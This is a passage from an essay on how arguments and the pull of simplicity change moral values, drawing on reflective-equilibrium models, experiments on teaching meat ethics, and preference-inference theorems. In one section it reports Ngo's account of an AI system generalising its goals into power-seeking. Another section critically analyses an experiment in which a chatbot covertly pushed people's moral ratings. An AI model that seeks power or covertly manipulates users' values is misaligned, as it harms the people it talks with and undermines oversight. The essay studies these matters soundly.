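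Now she adjusts her commitments. If she accepts the principle and decides that eating pork is wrong, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94, which gives a Z of 0.994. If she accepts the principle but still thinks eating pork is fine, account is 0.94 and faithfulness is 1, which gives a Z of 0.978. She decides that eating pork is wrong because that gives the higher Z. Her theory now implies exactly what she believes, and repeating either step would change nothing.

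Other αs give different results. If she swaps the numbers for account and faithfulness, she still adopts the principle but keeps her opinion about pork, so she contradicts herself. With 0.75 on account, 0.15 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, she prefers the list of three judgements and rejects the principle. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the αs, which earlier descriptions of the method left unspecified.

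The result also depends on which principles she considers. She could have adopted the principle that it is wrong to make animals suffer for our pleasure unless they are pigs. This is still one principle, so it is just as systematic as the version without the exception, and it fits her commitments better because it implies all three of her original judgements. If it were on the list, she would choose it whenever account had any weight, and she would go on eating pork. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that they measure simplicity by counting principles and ignore how complicated each one is. They deal with this by leaving complicated principles off the list, but then someone has to decide which principles are simple before the process starts.

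### Where people end up

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on a topic with seven questions. In one case, two contradictory principles accounted equally well for a person's initial commitments. Whichever she adopted, she had to reverse one commitment and drop another. The two outcomes had the same Z, so a random choice early in the process determined which one she reached.

They then tried 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of cases the person ended in the best position available from her starting point, as measured by Z, and in three quarters of those her theory implied exactly what she believed. When they varied the αs at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The stepwise process is good at finding the best position for one person, but we can't infer from this whether two people would find the same one.

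Later simulations of the same model addressed this with 13,000 randomly generated topics and two starting points for each. About 77% of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium (a best position in which theory and commitments match exactly) led to only one. But when a topic's two starting points each led to only one, they led to the same one just 27% of the time. The process did reduce conflict, raising the share of compared pairs of positions that were logically compatible from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

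Another set of simulations tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. The starting points for a topic typically led to about 22 different full equilibria. For every question, some of these equilibria included the answer yes and others the answer no, so the process eliminated most combinations of opinions without ruling out any individual opinion. If moral questions behave similarly, someone who wants to keep believing that pork is fine can probably find a coherent set of views that includes it, though she may have to start from different judgements about other things.

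Such figures may not generalise far, partly because randomly generated topics may not resemble ethics. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) also compared four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended so heavily on the αs and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about how well it performs.

### Treating exceptions as errors

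The model assumes that people will give up judgements for a better theory. Another reader of *Fake Utility Functions* later asked why people are willing to do this. Hedonism, utilitarianism and egoism each explained many of this reader's moral intuitions, but none explained all of them. People still adopt such theories, and the intuitions that conflict with the theory then seem to weaken or disappear.

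The reader hypothesised that people rely on a habit that works well elsewhere. When most of their intuitions about a subject fit a pattern and a few do not, they assume the few are mistakes and replace them with ones derived from the pattern. Suppose a strip of card 17 cm long and 2 cm wide looks bigger to you than a square with 6 cm sides. Most of your other judgements of size agree with area, and the strip's area is 34 square centimetres while the square's is 36, so you conclude that the square is bigger and your first impression was wrong.

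With the card, you could check by cutting the strip into pieces and laying them on the square. The woman who decides that her opinion about pork was a mistake has no obvious way to check. Her only evidence is that the opinion does not fit the pattern.

### Meeting theories in different orders

On this hypothesis, thoughtful people could also end up with different moral theories for two reasons. They may have started with different intuitions, or with the same intuitions in different strengths. Or they may have started with identical intuitions but met the theories in a different order. If a person accepts the first theory that fits well enough, it reshapes her other intuitions, so a theory that would once have satisfied her no longer does.

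Two sisters, Ruth and Joan, might have the same intuitions about ten situations, some of which favour other people and some themselves.

| What their intuitions favour | Situations | Utilitarianism agrees | Egoism agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts that benefit everyone, such as keeping a promise to a business partner | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Other people, such as missing a concert to save a drowning stranger | 3 | Yes | No |
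| Themselves, such as keeping savings that would do more good elsewhere | 3 | No | Yes |

Each theory matches seven of the ten intuitions, and both sisters will accept any theory that matches at least seven. Ruth reads a utilitarian book first. She accepts the theory, decides that her three self-interested intuitions were errors, and comes to think she should give her savings away. When she later reads a defence of egoism, it now matches only four of her ten intuitions, so she rejects it. Joan reads the same books in the opposite order and becomes an egoist. The sisters agreed about all ten situations at the start and now disagree about six.

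The effect doesn't require a theory to change every intuition that conflicts with it. If utilitarianism had changed only one of Ruth's three self-interested intuitions, egoism would have matched six, which is still too few. The effect occurs because each sister revises her intuitions before she has looked at the alternatives. The woman in the formal model considers every theory at every step, so the order in which she hears of them doesn't matter. Real people can't do this, so Ruth and Joan are more realistic in this respect.

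The order of cases can matter as well as the order of theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions about its features, such as YYYN. Each person has a rule made up of a model case and a tolerance. She accepts a case if the share of its answers that differ from the model's is within her tolerance. If her intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or change the model.

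Suppose two people have YYYN as their model and tolerate one difference. Both feel that they should accept NYYY, which differs from the model in two answers. One changes her model to NYYN and the other changes hers to YYYY. Each new rule accepts five cases, but the two rules have only NYYY and the original model, YYYN, in common, even though both people started with the same rule and had the same intuition about NYYY.

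In the simulations, groups whose members started with different rules reached almost as many equilibria as they had members. Groups that shared a starting rule reached fewer, but they still tended to split. They split more when a larger proportion of cases provoked intuitions, because each conflict gave members another chance to choose differently, and when members saw the cases in different orders. Members largely agreed only when they had nearly everything in common, including the order of cases and the way they resolved conflicts.

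The simulation probably exaggerates these effects because a person never reconsiders a case once she has accepted or rejected it, so her early verdicts restrict every later change of rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imposed this restriction to guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium, but they recognise that such guarantees may make it harder for people to reach the same one. The simulated people also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that conversation would help real communities agree.

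Philosophers usually treat reflective equilibrium as a provisional state that a new argument can upset. Yudkowsky and some of his readers use the term for the state a person would reach after considering every possible argument. Nobody has shown that a given person has exactly one such state, or that she would ever stop changing her mind.

### Whether the intuitions really change

Some readers of the simplification hypothesis doubted that adopting a simple theory changes people much. One argued that people keep their complicated motives and merely profess simple theories, which help them win arguments and attract allies. As evidence, this reader noted that every simple moral system recommends extreme behaviour if followed consistently, and hardly anyone behaves that way. The hypothesis's proponent replied that converts' intuitions and actions do shift towards the theory, even if converts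 never follow it completely. The reader accepted this but thought that the shift was small and that people sometimes choose a theory to justify what they already wanted to do.

The disagreement is partly about which part of a person changes. The author suggested that accepting a theory may greatly change what someone consciously endorses without giving them much more control over what they do. For example, people sometimes eat more than they want to. Another participant admitted to being too selfish and lazy to be a good utilitarian, but said that a year earlier they would have agreed to become one if offered the choice in the abstract. The formal model cannot settle the disagreement because its commitments are beliefs about right and wrong, and the woman who concludes that eating pork is wrong may still want it as much as before.

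A different reply was that people seldom discard the intuitions that don't fit. They reclassify them as instrumental values, or explain them as leftovers from the conditions in which humans evolved. A new utilitarian who loves her own children more than other people's might say that the world goes better when parents do so. Her behaviour would stay the same, and so might her terminal values. Yudkowsky's test is which value a person uses to justify the other. If she learns that children do better when a whole village raises them impartially, and then looks for another reason to favour her own, her love for them was never instrumental.

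The tendency to simplify may also be specific to certain cultures. One participant attributed it to a Western admiration, dating back to classical Greece, for theories with few axioms in any subject. Another thought it was more recent and came from the success of simple theories in physics. Someone offered the Ten Commandments as an older example, but another participant replied that few believers have taken them to be the whole of morality.

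Interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt provide some evidence that cultures differ in how readily people override an intuition that conflicts with a principle. He told people stories about disgusting but harmless acts, including one about a man and a dead chicken. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were as likely to be bothered as the other eleven groups he studied, but they were the only group that often set their disgust aside because nobody had been hurt. Of these students, 73% tolerated the chicken story, while working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that he needed to ask why it was wrong. The interviews do not show that the students' disgust got any weaker.

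### Ngo's account of value systematization

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, describes a similar process in *Value systematization*. He defines it as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. He compares this to Newtonian mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity. In science, people trade off simplicity against fit with the data, but when systematizing their values they trade it off against preserving their existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

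Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about welfare, from which many of those intuitions follow. They also have to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so he thinks the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In one of his milder examples, someone's separate worries about pollution, forests and whales turn into a general commitment to the environment. He notes that people rarely feel a need to systematize their tastes in food, so the drive to systematize may be unusually strong in morality.

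Ngo also describes an opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. Someone who cares about friendship in general may come to care mainly about particular friends. The two processes can work together. If all but one of a person's values have become cases of a single broad value, the exception accounts for much of the remaining complexity. Dropping it would simplify her values considerably, so she is more likely to drop it than when it was one exception among many.

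He wanted to explain how an AI system could acquire dangerous goals. A system that valued curiosity, new tools and a stock of resources might come to treat all three as cases of gaining power. A critic asked why a drive to systematise would be strong enough to overrule the values it was meant to organise. The critic suggested instead that people get used to thinking in general terms because it saves effort, and eventually forget that the general value was only a summary of the particular ones.

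Ngo answered that the particular values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Someone who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as a lie. She can settle these questions by adopting a simpler value, though this changes the values she began with. Another participant pointed out that she could instead make her rules more detailed, putting kindness first in some situations and honesty first in others. Chess players improve in this way, as they learn that a bishop's value depends on the pawns and pieces around it. Vagueness is therefore a reason to make values more definite, which may make them either simpler or more complicated.

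### What this means for the two views

A defender of the fixed-function view can treat this process as a kind of measurement, in which the woman's opinion about pork was an inaccurate reading of a standard she already had and the principle helped her correct it. Ruth and Joan are harder to explain this way, because they had the same ten intuitions and revised them in opposite directions. If they share a standard, at least one of them has moved away from it, so the method is an unreliable guide to what a person values. If their standards always differed, none of the ten intuitions revealed the difference, and the defender needs other evidence that it existed.

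The achievement function stays the same throughout the process, but it cannot be the person's fixed utility function because it ranks combinations of theories and commitments, not outcomes such as dinners. Two people with the same αs can end up disagreeing about pork because they started with different judgements.

The reprogrammable view explains the sisters more easily, if their desires changed along with their opinions. On this view, each acquired new terminal values that depended on what she read first. The process also changes the admissible set. Either sister could originally have accepted either theory, but once Ruth is a utilitarian, egoism no longer fits her intuitions well enough. Whether she could go back depends on what happens to the intuitions she gave up. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, they always retain some influence, because faithfulness compares her present commitments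 with her first ones. If she has really replaced them, as the simplification hypothesis suggests, they no longer influence her and can't lead her back. The hypothesis came with a warning that it is suspicious that the same habit could lead to theories as different as utilitarianism and egoism, and a recommendation not to adopt any theory irreversibly until someone understands why.

On either view, the attraction of simplicity can cause a change without justifying it. Moving 0.4 of the total weight from account to systematicity was enough to turn the woman in the example against pork, though she learned nothing new about pigs. A psychologist who knew her αs could have predicted the change without knowing whether she was right to make it. Similarly, a drive to systematize might explain why the commenter's simplicity rule seems attractive, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to follow it.

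## What experiments show, and whether behaviour can separate the two views

Ruth, Joan and the woman who gave up pork are invented. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether arguments have such effects on real people, and several of the most careful experiments are about meat.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that enjoying meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. These students discussed the article with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from farms. The other group read and discussed an article by Peter Singer on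 giving to charity.

Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but report eating it about as often.

About a week after the discussions, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold chosen to leave out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The reduction lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. Only one student seems to have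 become a vegetarian, while the others bought somewhat less meat.

The groups did not differ on a second measure. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and about a third used it. In each group, 18 students, or 10% of those who used the voucher, bought a meal without meat. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians.

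A researcher interviewed by Scientific American said she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out an unknown difference between the groups. Schwitzgebel suspected students had responded most to vegetarian classmates and teaching assistants, then to the video, and least to the argument. His co-authors thought reasoning might have mattered more than he did.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested these suspicions in another experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article, but showed the video to only about half of them and used mostly teaching assistants who ate meat. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the rise was about as large without the video. Meat's share of these students' purchases fell from 30% to 23%, but hardly changed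 among 226 students from outside the classes. The teaching assistant's diet made no detectable difference to purchases.

The video and the vegetarian teachers were therefore probably not essential, although the evidence is weaker for purchases than for opinions. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught. Among those who did not see the video, meat fell from 30% to 25% of purchases, and a difference at least that large would occur almost 5% of the time if the lesson had no effect.

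Students may still have influenced each other. At the end of the discussion, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

In *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior*, the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante (2017) registered a similar experiment with a different kind of argument. Some students at Occidental College heard a 50-minute talk about meat and climate change, which also covered the health benefits of eating less meat. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise the first results, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over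 three years found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal, so it is unclear whether the effect fades.

The fixed-function view can easily explain the effect of the talk. Someone who already cared about the climate and her health could learn that meat was bad for both and eat less of it without changing her values. Rachels's article is harder to classify because it combines facts about farms with a claim about how little the taste of meat should count. The students who bought less meat after reading it may have responded to either part.

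The students' stated opinions do not help much, because they were only loosely related to purchases. In the 2020 experiment, the correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. In the 2023 experiment, students who agreed that they would eat little or no factory-farmed meat for a month still bought meat in 17% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the others.

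Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggest two ways the lesson could have changed purchases without changing anyone's opinion. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong might have made a definite plan for the first time, such as choosing the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. Her beliefs about animals and her terminal values would stay the same. Another student might have started to find ham less appealing. If meat gave the woman at dinner only 2 more units of enjoyment than beans, instead of 4, it would score 2 − 3 = −1. She would refuse it without thinking animals more likely to suffer or giving their suffering more weight.

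### Arguments for giving to charity

The 2020 experiment on meat used students who read Singer's article on charity as a comparison group, but their answers also provide some evidence about the effect of his argument. Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked students whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. On a scale from −3 to +3, Singer's readers averaged −0.33 and the students who had read about meat averaged 0.04, so reading Singer's argument seems to have made students slightly less willing to follow it.

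Perhaps Singer's readers resented the challenge. But the article may also have changed how they understood the question, because Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. A student who had pictured yachts might realise that luxuries included her own restaurant meals and answer differently, even if she was as willing as before to give up either. The researchers did not measure donations, so these answers are not direct evidence of what students gave.

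An earlier review, Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), covered two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together the studies suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, though Schwitzgebel considered the research too limited to support a conclusion. The later success with meat may not extend to other subjects. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose meat partly because Californian students' opinions about it seemed likely to be unstable, and because a student who decides to eat less of it has obvious opportunities to do so several times a day.

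### How much moral choices vary without an argument

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently on two occasions, even when they have heard no argument in between. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as a problem for researchers who want to learn people's moral preferences from their choices. For example, a researcher might ask which of two patients should receive a kidney when one has waited longer and the other works more hours a week.

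A person may change her rule during such a survey, for instance simplifying it after the first few questions to save effort. Even if her values stay the same, she may answer inconsistently when the two patients seem almost equally deserving. Keswani and colleagues also consider people whose weights vary at random from one question to the next. Each of these patterns could look like the effect of an argument, but their results come from simulated people, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

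Suppose that each of 100 people has a 70% chance of choosing patient A each time a researcher asks. On average, 70 choose A the first time. When the researcher asks again a week later, about 21 of these 70 switch to B, and about 21 of the 30 who chose B switch to A. So about 42 people give a different answer the second time, although nothing about them has changed.

The switches cancel out, and the total for A is still 70. This kind of variation therefore need not distort an experiment that compares the averages of whole groups, as the meat experiments did. But a researcher who gave a lecture in favour of A only to the 30 people who had first chosen B would find that 21 of them now chose A, and might wrongly conclude that the lecture had persuaded them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually high or low first answer tend to give a more typical one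 the next time.

### Shifting moral judgements with a chatbot

Regression to the mean is a serious problem for one recent experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and covertly tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

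Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. If someone had given exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The chatbot tried to raise the rating of only 26 of the 47 people.

| Conversation | People | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
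| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed them, but regression to the mean would have moved them the same way. The stable average for neutral conversations does not rule this out, because high first ratings could have fallen and low ones risen without changing the average.

Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. They divided each change in rating by the first rating and counted movement in the direction the chatbot argued for as positive. Neutral conversations had no such direction, so for those they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 4 to 5. If the chatbot had argued for both changes, they would count as +0.125 and +0.25, an average of about 0.19. After neutral conversations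 they would count as −0.125 and +0.25, an average of about 0.06, so the same drift would look three times as large when the chatbot had argued for it.

In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues did compare scenarios with similar first ratings, by dividing the neutral scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. The ratings in these two sets had not changed detectably by the second rating, but the ratings in both sets of scenarios that the chatbot had argued about had. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain all of the immediate effect.

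The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. In the two weeks after the second rating, the high ratings of neutral scenarios fell too, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. Comparing the total change from the first rating to the third in both sets of high ratings would help distinguish these explanations, but they do not report that comparison.

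The neutral conversations were also not about the scenario, so they differed from the others in topic as well as in the chatbot's aim. Thinking about almost any case for five minutes may bring up considerations on both sides and make an extreme rating more moderate. A better experiment would include a chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side. It would also choose the direction of persuasion at random for every rating, so that the chatbot pushed some high ratings even higher.

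Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but this claim depends on effect sizes that don't match their other statistics. They report Cohen's *d*, which is an average difference divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary. When the same people experience both conditions, *d* for the differences equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. For the immediate difference on the overall measure, *t* was 3.514 with 51 people, so *d* should be 3.514/√51 = 0.49, not the 0.181 they print. Two weeks later, *t* was 2.081 with 45 people, which gives 0.31 instead of 0.413. With these corrections, the effect appears to have shrunk rather than more than doubled, as the printed figures suggest.

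Something similar happened with the ratings that the chatbot tried to raise. These rose by 1.25 points at first, and Teng and colleagues report a *d* of 1.576. With 26 people, this would imply a *t* of about 8, but the probability they report fits a *t* of about 4. The numbers agree if 1.576 is the standard deviation of the changes. In that case, *d* was 1.25/1.576 = 0.79 immediately after the conversation and 1.48/2.269 = 0.65 two weeks later. The average rating rose a little further in those two weeks, but not by a statistically significant amount.

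Even a perfectly measured change in these ratings might not be a change in terminal values. The chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency by raising points such as a person's motives, the pressure they were under, and whether the damage could be undone. Someone who had imagined the manager as greedy might now imagine him obeying the owner of the company, and would then be judging a different act by the same standard.

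Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently. If participants had come to care less about fairness, they might be expected to want milder punishments too. But this evidence is also inconclusive. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's arguments were not aimed at punishment and that people may judge punishment separately. The title's claim about lasting changes in moral values therefore goes beyond what the study measured.

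### Goals and ways of pursuing them

A larger experiment with better controls could show that an argument changed what people do, but it might not show whether their values had changed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not reveal her goals. They were studying AI systems that try to learn what people want by observing them, but the result applies to any observer.

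They represent everything a person would do as a policy, π, which gives her action in every situation. Her reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents her goals. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her rationality and all her biases, as well as any false beliefs, so on this account someone who corrects a belief has changed her planner. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of her behaviour if

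p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible set of goals.

Suppose the woman at dinner eats meat until she hears the argument about animals, and beans afterwards. Here are five explanations.

| Planner and reward function | What she wants | How she pursues it |
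|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To enjoy dinner and spare animals pain | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| (−p, −R) | To have a worse dinner and cause animals pain | By doing what would be sensible for someone with the opposite goals |

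The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever she actually does in a situation and 0 to everything else. The planner p_g always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so when it is combined with R_π it reproduces her behaviour exactly. This is the function that critics of fixed tastes complained about. In the last row, −p is the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Since the reward function in that row already has its signs reversed, the two reversals cancel:

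−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

All five explanations predict that she will eat the same dinners and give the same answers if someone asks why she changed her diet, since answering is also an action. Further observation wouldn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

This ambiguity is more serious than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility function, because reversing the sign of R turns her best outcome into her worst. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier theorem to someone who wants to help her without knowing which explanation is right. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function their loss, compared with the best they could have done, is at least half the largest possible loss.

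The theorem also applies to the disagreement between the fixed-function and reprogrammable views. The woman's change of diet fits an unchanged reward function and a planner that now includes better information about pigs. It fits equally well with an unchanged planner and a reward function that gives animals more weight after the argument.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not repair this

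Most of the explanations in the table are absurd, but a preference for simpler explanations would not rule them all out. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity and found that some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

To see why, take the shortest program that outputs any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour. One more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, produces her policy. From her policy, a few more short instructions produce the planner that ignores all goals, and an empty reward function to go with it. If these additions take at most c bits in total, then

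K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour takes 10,000 bits and that c is 200. The explanation that she wants nothing then takes at most 10,200. The same reasoning applies to the explanations that she wants to do exactly what she does, and that she wants to avoid it.

The sensible explanation and its reversal are also about equally simple. A short program can turn either into the other by reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function, so their shortest descriptions differ by at most c bits, the length of that program. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish a woman who wants to spare animals from one who wants to hurt them but always acts against her own wishes.

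These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a one-symbol program and every alternative is extremely long. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary programming languages. This assumption is reasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

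They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify exactly how irrational a person is. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to say which choices are mistakes and which express unusual preferences. People from different cultures disagree about this, and one person may answer differently depending on the order of the questions. So the explanation seems to contain a lot of information that is not in the behaviour itself. Even if this argument fails, simplicity still cannot distinguish the sensible explanation from its reversal.

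People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. For instance, when a father cooks for his children every evening, we assume he is trying to feed them, not trying to starve them and failing. An experiment on persuasion can also rely on such assumptions, but the researchers should state which ones.

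### A test that holds belief fixed

Suppose the woman chooses more or less sensibly and answers honestly. In the original example, meat's score fell from +1 to −2 either because she became more confident that animals suffer or because she gave their suffering more weight. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking her, before and after the argument, to assume that the animals certainly suffer. On that assumption, meat scores 4 − 10 = −6 before the argument.

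| What the argument did | Score of meat, using her own probability | Score if animals certainly suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | −6 |
| Raised her probability from 0.3 to 0.6 | −2 | −6 |
| Doubled the weight on harm | −2 | −16 |
| Raised her probability to 0.6 and the weight by half | −5 | −11 |

If the argument changed only her probability, her answer to the hypothetical question stays at −6, because that question sets the probability to 1. If the argument doubled the weight she gives to harm, her answer falls to −16. If it changed both, the researcher can calculate each. In the last row, harm now has a weight of 4 − (−11) = 15, so her probability is (4 − (−5))/15 = 0.6.

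The researcher has to find out how strongly she prefers the beans, because she would choose them whether the meat scored −6 or −16. One way is to offer a meat dinner that she would enjoy more than the beans by, say, 12 units instead of 4. With the original weight it scores 12 − 10 = +2 and she eats it, but with the doubled weight it scores 12 − 20 = −8 and she refuses. The researcher can vary how good the dinner is to find the point at which she starts choosing the meat.

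This experiment would need many people because answers vary at random. The researcher could randomly assign them to hear the argument, discuss the same subject without an argument, or discuss something else, and then question them again some weeks later. If the fixed-function view is right about a lecture on pigs' nervous systems, the lecture should change people's own scores but not their answers to the hypothetical question. A speech with no new information is a better test of the reprogrammable view.

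The test assumes that people can set their own beliefs aside. Before the argument, the woman might not quite accept the supposition and might answer as though the probability were 0.5, so that meat scores 4 − 5 = −1. If she finds the supposition easier to accept after the argument and answers as though the probability were 1, the score falls to −6. She then appears to care more about animals, although her weights have not changed.

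The supposition must also cover every fact that matters to her. An argument might convince her that each dinner causes twice as much pain as she had thought. Her hypothetical score would then fall from −6 to −16, as if she had doubled the weight on harm. To prevent this, the researcher would have to specify that the animals suffer, how much they suffer, and how far her purchase contributes to it.

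The test also assumes that she enjoys meat as much as before, since she compares harm with enjoyment. Footage from a slaughterhouse might spoil the taste, so that she no longer enjoyed meat more than beans. The hypothetical score would then fall from −6 to −10 even though her concern for animals had not changed. Measuring her preference in money would raise a similar problem if the argument also changed how much she cared about money, as Singer's article on charity is meant to do.

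Hypothetical answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Students in the meat experiments often bought food they had called unethical, so researchers should prefer real choices where they can. Researchers can't establish with certainty that pigs suffer, but they could use a harm that nobody doubts, such as taking money from another participant.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the test can only distinguish a change in values from a change in factual beliefs. A defender of the fixed-function view can still say that the argument changed a moral belief rather than the woman's values. Suppose she was unsure how much animal suffering matters, and split her credence equally between a theory on which the harm counts for 20 and one on which it counts for nothing. The harm then counted for 10 on average, so meat scored −6 if animals certainly suffered. If an argument convinces her that the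 first theory is true, the harm counts for 20 and meat scores −16.

The researcher could try to rule this out by asking her to suppose that the harm counts for 20. But then her answer would follow from that supposition, and the researcher would not learn how much weight she herself gives to animals.

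## What the minimum-complexity rule would select

Mindermann and Armstrong showed that simplicity cannot reveal what a person already wants. The commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* instead wanted to use it to choose among the utility functions a person could come to have. The result therefore doesn't refute the commenter's rule, but it suggests that the function with the shortest description may be absurd. Working out what the rule would select requires an exact definition of description length.

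### Kolmogorov complexity

Choose a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, such as a string of digits, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min {length of p : p prints x}.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π also have low complexity, although they look patternless. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length.

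For a utility function, K is the length of the shortest program that takes any outcome and computes its utility to any requested precision. The program has to include whatever it needs to recognise the things that matter, such as an animal in pain, which is one reason to expect human values to take many bits.

The definition depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every x,

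|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

Suppose the shortest Java program that prints x is 5,000 bits long, and someone has written a 300-bit Lisp program that can run any Java program. Together they make a 5,300-bit Lisp program that prints x, so x is at most 300 bits more complex in Lisp than in Java. Likewise, the length of a Java program that can run any Lisp program limits how much more complex x can be in Java than in Lisp, and both limits are the same for every x.

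The constant matters little for very long objects but a lot for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore consider it not very meaningful to say that a particular object has a complexity of 5,000. Kolmogorov was more optimistic. In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he expected the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* to differ between reasonable languages by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make it almost uniquely defined.

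### Why nobody can compute it

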